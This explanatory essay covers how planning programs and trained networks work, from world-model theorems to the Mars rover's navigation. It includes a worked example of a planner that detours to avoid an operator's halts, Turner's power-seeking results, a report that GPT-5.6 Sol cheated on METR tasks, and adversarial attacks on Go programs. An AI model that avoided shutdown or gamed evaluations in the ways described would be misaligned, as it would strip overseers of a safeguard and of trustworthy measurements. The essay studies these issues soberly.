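The error bound of 0.75 is useless, since a guess of one half is never wrong by more than 0.5. But an agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with a thousand subgoals must have a fairly accurate model.

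The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose a car-park barrier opens 30% of the time when a robot drives up to it. The robot's goal is to drive up ten times and see the barrier open either at most r times or more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of these two outcomes. When r is 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance. When r is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance. A perfect agent therefore changes its bet between r = 2 and r = 3, which shows that the barrier opens about three times in ten. An agent that makes mistakes may change its bet too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. More attempts make the estimate more precise, but they also make the goal deeper.

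The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, then at a depth of 1,000 and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability. An agent could therefore reach that level of competence without representing the event at all.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the desired state next. If it has two actions to choose from, the same choice is right whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect one-step agent put no useful limits on any of the probabilities. A thermostat is close to such an agent, since it responds to the current temperature and does not plan.

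The paper also tests the method on agents trained with increasing amounts of experience in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovers a model from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition on δ. The average error of the recovered models still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the formula predicts. This is encouraging, though the test world was very small.

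In this theorem, "general" means good at many goals within one world, which can be as small as a road map with four junctions. A program that could follow any list of stops on such a map would be general in this sense, but still narrow because it can only drive. The theorem is more informative about a neural network that learned to navigate without being given a map than about A*, whose map anyone can already inspect, because it implies that a map can be recovered from the network's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

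The theorem also doesn't imply that a capable agent must represent its own off switch. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent shutdown because no action leads out of it. A temporary halt would meet that condition, but if it is rare enough, the agent could be competent without representing it.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and to worlds they can't fully observe. This version requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent could meet a looser standard by tossing a coin between the two bets. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise, each goal being a choice between two lists of subgoals.

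The extension holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. After its first action, it does best to move more or less at random, and it uses its knowledge only to choose which bet to take. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could succeed without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might be false if the agent were penalized for slow progress, so this version may not apply to a route planner, whose objective counts every minute.

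### Whether most objectives favour staying on

Alexander Turner and colleagues studied instrumental goals in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They took an objective that gives each state a value and considered every way of shuffling those values among the states. Suppose one action keeps open a set of possible futures, and a second keeps open a copy of that set, with the states relabelled, plus some extra futures. They proved that at least as many of the shuffled objectives favour the second action as favour the first.

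For example, a car comes to a fork. The left road ends at a depot where the operator switches the car off for good. The right road leads to an airport, a station and a hospital, and the car can stay at any of them. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these four end points. In 18 of them, the highest value is on the right, so a planner that considers only where it ends up takes the right road. With 99 destinations on the right, it would take that road in 99% of the assignments.

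The theorem assumes a planner that always makes the best choice, in a fully observable world with finitely many states. The version about end points also assumes that the planner gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present. Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

The theorem also concerns the share of possible objectives that favour staying on, but people don't choose objectives at random. A satnav's makers chose its objective deliberately, so that share is weak evidence of whether the satnav's objective favours staying on.

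The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. If the car could be switched off in any of three parking bays, and each bay were a separate end point in the model, each side of the fork would have three end points. Half of the assignments would then favour the depot.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined a superintelligence with random desires about how the whole world turns out. After such an agent is switched off, the world can carry on in many ways, some of which the agent might prefer. Gallow found that rational choice still favours actions that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence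 would probably cause a catastrophe.

Gallow and Turner agree that having more choices later tends to be useful. A program that stays on often has more choices later, so this tendency can favour staying on in particular cases. Gallow's criticism mainly applies to the step from that tendency to a confident forecast about machines whose objectives nobody knows. When a narrow program's objective is known, people can calculate which action that objective favours without counting possible objectives.

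### A trip that may be halted

In this example with invented numbers, a planner's objective is 100 minus the trip time in minutes if the car arrives, and 0 if the operator halts the trip. Route A takes 10 minutes but passes a depot, where the operator halts the car with probability 0.3. Route B takes 14 minutes and avoids the depot.

| Planner | Expected payment on A | Expected payment on B | Choice |
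|---|---|---|---|
| Model omits halting | 90 | 86 | A |
| Model includes halting, and a halted trip pays 0 | 0.7 × 90 = 63 | 86 | B |
| Model includes halting, and a halted trip pays 90 | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 90 = 90 | 86 | A |

The first two rows differ only in the model; the goal and the search are the same. The planner in the second row avoids the operator just as it would avoid roadworks, and it has no separate goal of staying in control. The operator sees only a car that takes four minutes longer than necessary. If the operator had good reasons for halting 30% of the trips, the detour removes a useful safeguard.

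Route A remains better than the detour if the probability of a halt is below about 4.4%, or if a halted trip yields more than about 77.

A fixed reward of 90 for being halted can cause the opposite problem. Suppose traffic slows route A to 30 minutes and route B to 25. Route B now gives a reward of 75. Route A gives 70 if the car arrives and 90 if the operator halts it, an average of 76. The planner therefore chooses route A, the slower one, because the car might be halted there.

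To avoid both problems, the reward for a halted trip has to match the reward the same trip would have brought without the halt. Stuart Armstrong has proposed this approach, which he calls "utility indifference". It removes the planner's reason to avoid the depot but gives it no reason to keep the halting equipment working.

The causal test can detect the difference between these planners without access to their code. Kenton and colleagues applied it to an agent whose decisions a human can override, and observed that such an agent will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about the overrides. A tester could raise the probability of a halt from zero to 0.3, tell the program about the change, and see whether its route changes. The planners in the first and third rows would keep to A, and the one in the second row would switch to B. The tester doesn't have to decide whether any of them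 is an agent. But the halts have to be frequent enough, because at a rate of 4% the planner in the second row would also keep to A, and the tester couldn't distinguish it from the other two.

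## Controlled experiments on trained programs

Training leaves no written record of a program's objective or of how it chooses actions, so researchers have to infer both from experiments. They mostly use games, because in a game they can run the same test thousands of times.

### Running right instead of fetching the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. Software generated the levels, so a network could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand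 end, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The networks still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a program keeps its abilities in a changed environment but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. Falling into the first pit would have been a different failure, a loss of the ability itself.

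The ability carried over because the obstacles varied from level to level, so only skills that worked on many layouts scored well. The coin was always in the same place, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn whichever is easier in such cases. The imagined planner that looks for car parks instead of destinations would go wrong for the same reason.

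More varied training largely fixed the problem. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the networks went for it far more reliably in tests, and higher percentages helped further. In a training set of 100,000 levels, that is 2,000 levels where running right can miss the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could handle coins placed anywhere. This fix works only if somebody thinks to move the coin. In a less artificial task, the makers may not know which features happened to occur together in training.

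The score alone can make the mistake look like partial success. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the standard way got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the right. The paper suggests that the extra 3.63 points came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. It also proposes a training method that lets the agent keep learning in the new levels without reward information, and reports that this agent learned to seek the coin.

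Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the networks had learned instead. "Go right" and "go to the wall" fit the first test equally well, so the researchers made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The trained system has a second part, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. This second part had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

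In another test, the researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent's score was limited by how many keys it found, and collecting them became an instrumental goal. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

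None of these agents needs to contain a planner. A rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce much of the behaviour in CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate a hidden planner. They also applied Orseau and colleagues' method for distinguishing agents from devices. In a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as a path to the correct position. A test for agency can therefore assign a high probability of agency to a program with the wrong goal.

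A satnav built on A* can't make this mistake because the user types in the destination that it searches for, whereas a network that learned to drive from rewards has no such entry that anyone can check.

### A network that learned to plan

The clearest evidence that training can produce a planner nobody programmed comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Like STRIPS planning, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete in general.

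Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on up to 900,000 levels without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. Its memory is a set of grids that match the board, which it updates three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of levels it had not seen in training. Two networks with a planner's structure built in solved 84% and 56%. When the new network was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance dropped by 3.5%.

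Guez and colleagues argued from their network's behaviour that it was planning. It handled new situations, learned from fairly little data and did better with more time to compute, as a planner should. An elaborate collection of rules of thumb might do the same, so later researchers looked inside the network.

Bush, Chung and colleagues used probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A probe is a small formula that reads one piece of information from a network's activity. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. One probe uses a square's 32 numbers from one layer to predict whether, and in which direction, the player will later push a box off that square. For each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never), the probe multiplies the 32 numbers by that answer's own 32 weights and adds up the results.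 It then picks the answer with the highest total.

Suppose each square had only two numbers. The activity at one square is (1, 3), the weights for "right" are (2, 0), and the weights for "up" are (0, 1). "Right" scores 2 and "up" scores 3, so the probe's output is "up".

Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. When they applied the probes to every square at once, the outputs formed arrows that usually joined into paths from boxes to targets before the player had made the moves. To check whether the probes were working out these paths themselves, the researchers trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the network's activity. These did far worse, so the information about future moves was already in the network.

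### Changing the plan from inside

A plan that researchers can read from a network might still have no influence on its moves. Bush and colleagues tested this by adding a probe's weights for a chosen answer to the network's activity. In the two-number example, adding the weights for "right" to (1, 3) gives (3, 3). "Right" now scores 6 and "up" still scores 3, so the probe's answer is "right". The network then continues computing from the altered numbers.

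The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, and the unedited network took the short one. They then edited the network to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to add an arrow at the start of the long route. Edits to the third layer sent the player the long way in 98.8% of trials and made it push a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of the same size with random weights succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials. This is strong evidence that the plan helps to cause the moves, though it is weaker for some layers. In the first layer, for example, box edits worked in 56.2% of trials. The 200 levels of each type were also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

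*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on hard levels not designed for the purpose. The researchers' probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Editing the plan redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into a hopeless position. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if it could produce any alternative direction that avoided such a position, the figure rose to 82.5%. If they stopped editing partway through, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

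The following year, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the plan can be read without probes. The network's memory contains 96 grids of numbers, called channels. Some of these correspond to a direction, so a high number in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. The researchers repeatedly erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

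They also traced how the network builds a plan. It first marks a few squares next to each box and each target. Learned weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, usually in a straight line until the path has to turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so another path can grow from an earlier square. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

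This account was precise enough for the researchers to predict how to improve the network. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and long paths faded before they were complete. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks that they trained separately.

### What extra computing time adds

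Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level so the network could keep computing on an unchanged board. Its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% from six such steps and a slight decline beyond 16 steps.

When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five extra steps, or 15 rounds of computation, the arrows from the probes matched the player's eventual moves better as the rounds went on. Among copies of the network saved during training, those with clearer arrows gained more from extra time, as one would expect if the network uses the time to improve its plan.

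In the levels the network could solve only with extra time, it had been pushing the first box about four steps too early, before its plan was long enough to show that the push would block a later box.

The network also learned to gain extra time for planning, although none of its actions was designed for that. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 had four possible actions, all of them moves, so it could not wait. It sometimes walked in a circle before a push that it could not undo, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Each step lost 0.1 points and finishing a level earned 10, so a six-step circle raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. Gaining planning time in this way is a harmless and very small example of an instrumental goal.

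### Whether the network searches

Researchers in this area all agree that the network represents a plan and uses it, but they are less sure that it searches the way A* does. Bush and colleagues saw it abandon a route that looked promising for a longer one that worked, and compared its method to a search that runs from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number that rated each candidate plan and could not find one. The levels where extra time helped the network were also not the ones where A* has to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several complete plans and choose the best.

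In the later work on path channels, path fragments compete and the strongest survive, but nothing in the published mechanism adds up a total for each route. Training has produced a hidden planner here if the term is defined loosely, but it is still an open question whether the program meets a strict definition that requires it to score alternatives.

The plan consists of steps and pushes on a grid. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels. The others stand for directions, boxes, targets and the player, and none of them represents a person or a switch. The network's design also favours this kind of discovery, because its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say nobody has settled whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic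 environment.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

The CoinRun networks failed in a changed environment, but Go programs can fail on an ordinary board under the ordinary rules. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. When it examines 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

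In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It then won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

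The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat, but it defeats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this only one move before it loses the whole ring. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. The adversary also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against.

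Amateurs avoid this kind of loss because they learn a general idea of when a surrounded group is in danger, and they apply it to a ring as to any other shape. KataGo's network seems to have learned a method of judging groups that works in nearly all positions that arise in self-play. Both copies of the program have the same blind spot, so nothing in self-play steers the game towards positions that expose it.

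KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that used a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, exploiting the same weakness in a slightly different way.

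Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, after the developers had added many more positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat that adversary. For the third, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently from KataGo's, to test whether the design of KataGo's network caused its vulnerability.

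| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

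The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different amounts of computing for each attack. The defences did make the programs harder to beat. After the nine rounds, for example, one new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Still, each defended program lost to a newly trained adversary, usually through another version of the ring. Humans find the versions similar and about equally easy to handle. Because the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness.

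In the experiments, learning to resist any attack that stayed the same took little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

These results show that a narrow program's average score can hide a weakness. Every ring position is legal, so it lies within the domain that KataGo's makers trained it for. Players, including professionals, had used the program for years without finding the weakness, because it hardly matters until somebody looks for it. Trading programs and spam filters, unlike a satnav, have opponents trying to lead them into their worst case.

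### Language models and classical planners

The programs described so far each learned or worked in a single domain. A large language model can attempt almost any task, but for several years researchers found that such models planned badly. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives an example from the blocks puzzle. The researchers kept the puzzle the same but replaced the usual terms with unrelated words, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "stack" became "overcome". The language model tended to keep producing the original actions instead of using the new terms.

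Renaming the actions in a task tests whether a program uses the task's structure or the meaning of its words. In the garage example, "open the door" could become "q7" and "drive out" could become "m2". A STRIPS planner still finds the same four-step plan, since it only matches preconditions with effects and ignores what the names mean. A person or a language model can no longer guess from the names that q7 has to come before m2.

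Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared newer models with classical planners, which search through states by explicit rules. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks to arrange or plans of more than 1,000 steps. Every program received the same formal description of each task, and the language models could not use other software. A separate program checked each language model's plan and rejected any that broke the rules. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the tasks again. They have since added results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026.

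| Program | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, a widely used classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar, a 2023 competition winner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

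GPT-5 matched LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both competition winners. Renaming reduced the number of tasks solved by about a quarter for GPT-5 and by less than 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for tasks like these.

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu depends on which domains the researchers chose. Gemini solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in two domains, making sandwiches and tightening nuts, where the plans repeat the same pattern of actions. It solved 25 fewer in the other six. Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 elevator tasks to Gemini's 36, and 31 rover tasks to Gemini's 16.

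The random names also didn't always hide which puzzle Gemini was solving. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified a familiar puzzle from its structure alone, such as Sokoban from the pattern of pushing objects on a grid. It may then have used what it had learned about that puzzle in training. But it never identified four of the eight domains, and in those it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, so remembered puzzles can't explain most of its success. In the blocks domain, it often took the shortcut of putting every block on the table first.

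The classical planners needed far fewer computing resources than DeepSeek-R1. They ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a 30-minute limit, and typically solved a task in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy use at orders of magnitude. A delivery firm that plans thousands of routes a day would have little reason to pay for the extra computing.

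A classical planner's plan is also guaranteed to be valid for the description the planner received, whereas a language model's plan may contain an impossible step, so somebody has to check it. The researchers counted any valid plan as a success, but they write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest one.

LAMA isn't confined to one subject either, since the same program solved tasks about elevators and sandwiches. Corrêa and colleagues gave every program the states, actions and effects, so their experiment did not test the difference Foster emphasised, between planning from a complete description and having to work one out.

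### Hours of work and years of running

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures general-purpose agents by the length of the tasks they can do. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

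That figure is at the limit of what the test can measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a single success or failure changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR (2026) had already written in January that its suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

In a newer test, in June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

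The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, and the agent may finish much sooner or later. It also depends on the choice of tasks, which METR selected to reflect the skills that research and software engineering require. A very narrow program of a few lines, for example, can list the steps of the twenty-switch puzzle almost at once, while a person taking one step a second would need about 291 hours. That program would have a very long time horizon on a suite of switch puzzles, but none on METR's suite.

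How long a program can run without help is a separate matter. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task would imply about a 96% chance for a one-hour task and 18% for a 40-hour task. Real failures are less regular, but mistakes in a long project tend to affect the work that follows. A satnav avoids this problem because it never has to complete a long project. At two trips a day, it plans 7,300 trips in ten years, but each starts with a new destination and the car's current position, so a wrong turn on one trip doesn't affect the next.

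## The record of deployed systems

People prepare much more carefully for programs that act in the physical world than for programs like KataGo, which can start another game after a loss, because a failure such as a rover tipping over on Mars can be permanent. The results depend on that preparation as well as on the software. This is clear from the driving software on NASA's Perseverance rover, an emergency landing system for small aircraft, and Waymo's robotaxis in American cities.

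### How Perseverance chooses its next metre

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory decide where the Perseverance rover goes and send it a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover's planner, ENav, finds a path from each waypoint to the next. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes the cycle that ENav repeats about every metre.

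The rover photographs the ground with a pair of cameras. Small differences between the two pictures give the distance to each point, and ENav uses these distances to update a map of the ground's height around the rover. It then gives each patch of ground a penalty based on its slope, its roughness and the time needed to cross it. Ground that is too steep, or that the engineers have put off limits, gets an infinite penalty. Ground that the cameras have not yet seen gets a higher penalty than flat ground, but the planner can still choose a route across it.

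Perseverance can't steer while it is rolling, so it either turns on the spot or drives along an arc of fixed curvature. In the version that Abcouwer and colleagues tested, ENav starts with 14 possible turns, including no turn. To each turn it adds one of 11 three-metre arcs, then a second three-metre arc, again one of 11. That gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 candidate paths, each about six metres long.

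ENav sorts the paths by total penalty, which includes the time the manoeuvres take, a penalty for the ground along the path, and the lowest penalty for getting from the end of the path to the goal. It estimates the last part with Dijkstra's algorithm, which works like A* with every heuristic estimate set to zero.

This ranking doesn't check exactly where the six wheels will stand, so a second procedure, called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), checks the paths again, beginning with the top-ranked one. At regular intervals along the path, it finds the highest and lowest ground that each wheel could be resting on. From these it works out the worst possible tilt and suspension angles, and the smallest possible gap under the rover's belly. If any of them breaks a limit, ENav rejects the path. For example, if the smallest possible gap is 22 centimetres and the minimum allowed is 25, ENav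 rejects the path, even though the real gap would probably be wider than 22.

Once a path passes, ENav checks some of the others and picks the best-scoring one that passed. The rover drives only the first metre of that path, or turns through the first 30 degrees, before the cycle starts again with new pictures. An error about ground five metres away therefore does little harm if the next few pictures correct it.

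Each ACE check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's slow computer. Checking every path every 25 centimetres would take more than 22,000 checks and over three minutes, so the ranking has to put safe paths near the top. If a cycle needs more than about 275 checks, the rover finishes its current manoeuvre before ENav has chosen the next one, and has to stop and wait. Simulations predicted that this would happen in 20% of cycles on difficult ground.

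Abcouwer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which ground ACE would reject, and used its predictions to improve the ranking. In simulations, this greatly reduced the number of checks, and the rover reached its goal at least as often as before. Because ACE still checked every path before the simulated rover took it, a wrong prediction could waste time or lead to a longer route, but it could not send the rover along a path ACE would have rejected.

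### What people decide before a drive

ENav detects large rocks and steep slopes by their shape, but it can't detect sand that way. NASA explains that human planners mark sandy areas in advance as "keep-out zones". They also set the limits on tilt and clearance and the time the drive must end, and provide a table of how much the wheels are likely to slip on each slope.

Several rules can stop the rover. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares the rover's actual tilt with a fixed limit eight times a second, regardless of what ENav has planned. Others respond to slipping wheels or too much current in a motor. The rover also stops when ENav finds no acceptable path. The engineers log every interruption as a "fault", even when it is intended. A drive under AutoNav, the self-driving system that includes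 ENav, should normally end in a fault because the rover is meant to keep going until its time runs out.

None of these rules lets the rover pick a different destination. At Midtoya, the scientists wanted to reach an area of bedrock, but the slope leading to it was sandy and the rover's slip exceeded 94%, meaning it moved less than 6 metres when its wheels turned far enough to cover 100. The scientists gave up on the bedrock and chose another destination.

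### Three quarters or nine tenths

*Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, breaks down Perseverance's driving by mode up to 11 December 2025, the mission's sol (Martian day) 1,710. By then the engineers had commanded about 42.3 kilometres of driving.

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total | Longest in one sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hazards | Maps the ground and drives around obstacles | 31.86 km | 75.3% | 403 m |
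| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth, but stops if the map shows an obstacle | 0.26 km | 0.6% | 39 m |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth and ignores any map it makes | 9.91 km | 23.4% | 93 m |

These modes account for all but 0.7% of the distance. Yet Maimone and colleagues also write that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously. The difference comes from a broad definition of "autonomously", which Verma and colleagues give. It includes hazard avoidance (75.1% of the distance up to sol 1,265), guarded driving (0.6%), and any unguarded driving during which the rover was also mapping the ground (15.3%), for a total of 91%.

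During that 15.3%, the software analysed the ground but did not influence where the rover went. The earlier paper *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) used a more accurate word, reporting that the mission had used AutoNav to "evaluate" 88% of the first 17.7 kilometres. If autonomy means choosing one's own steps, the right figure is about 75%.

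Perseverance has driven itself for a much larger share of its distance than Opportunity, which NASA operated on Mars from 2004 to 2018 and which used its self-driving software for only about 5% of its distance. Perseverance has a second computer and a dedicated image-processing chip, so it can plan its route while moving. It averages 93 metres an hour when it avoids hazards itself and 82 when it drives without checking for them. Engineers choose the mode and have had to take over on some of the hardest ground, so these speeds are not a fair comparison between the program and the engineers.

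### Ground that was too difficult

In March 2024 Perseverance reached an area with more rocks and steeper slopes than it had encountered before, and several drives ended because ENav found no path. For the next two months, human planners sent the rover only as far as they could see that the ground was safe. Their drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres under AutoNav. The planners got the rover through, so there were usable paths that ENav's cautious limits had ruled out.

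The engineers then reviewed those limits. They raised the maximum tilt ENav could plan for from 16 to 20 degrees and reduced the required gap under the belly from 25 to 20 centimetres, which would allow the 22-centimetre gap in the earlier example. In August 2024 the rover began to climb towards the crater's rim, and its first two uphill drives stopped short because ENav found no path on the steep ground. After running thousands of simulated drives, the engineers raised the tilt limit again, to 24 degrees. They did not change the separate rule that stops the rover at 25 degrees.

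Verma and colleagues wrote that autumn that ENav had stopped running out of paths after the second change. Four of the five drives after that change still ended early because the wheels slipped too much on loose sand.

ENav had worked for three years with the original settings, mostly on fairly flat ground. The planner has no way to test whether a limit is too strict, because the limits are fixed inputs, like the road weights in a satnav. The rover couldn't use looser limits until a team that included some of the program's original developers decided to relax them.

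### Ground with nothing to see

Mars has no satellite navigation, so Perseverance estimates how far it has moved by tracking rocks and other features from one picture to the next, a method called visual odometry. It also uses this to measure how much its wheels slip.

In November and December 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so plain that the software often found nothing to follow. The method failed 34 times on this stretch, which was 42% of all its failures in nearly five years. Over the whole mission it worked 99.83% of the time. These figures imply about 81 failures in roughly 48,000 attempts, or one in about 590. Failures cluster where the ground looks the same in every direction, so the average understates the risk there.

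The first two drives on this stretch ended in faults. For the third, the engineers switched off the rule that normally stops the rover after repeated failures, and required only one successful reading every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and they knew the rover could free itself even if its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The failures continued for the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more features. The program on its own could only have stopped again, because its model did not include the knowledge of the wheels and soil needed to decide that the rule was safe to relax.

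### When the rover is unsure where it is

Even when visual odometry works, small errors add up. The rover's estimate of its position can be wrong by up to 35 metres on a long drive, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

ENav enlarges the keep-out zones on its map as the rover's position becomes less certain. Suppose two patches of sand lie 40 metres apart. If the rover's position could be wrong by 5 metres, ENav adds 5 metres to each patch, which leaves a gap of 30 metres to drive through. If the position could be wrong by 20 metres, the gap disappears and the rover stops, although it may be on good ground. Engineers on Earth then have to work out where the rover is by comparing its pictures with photographs taken from orbit, and send it the corrected position. This can take a day or more.

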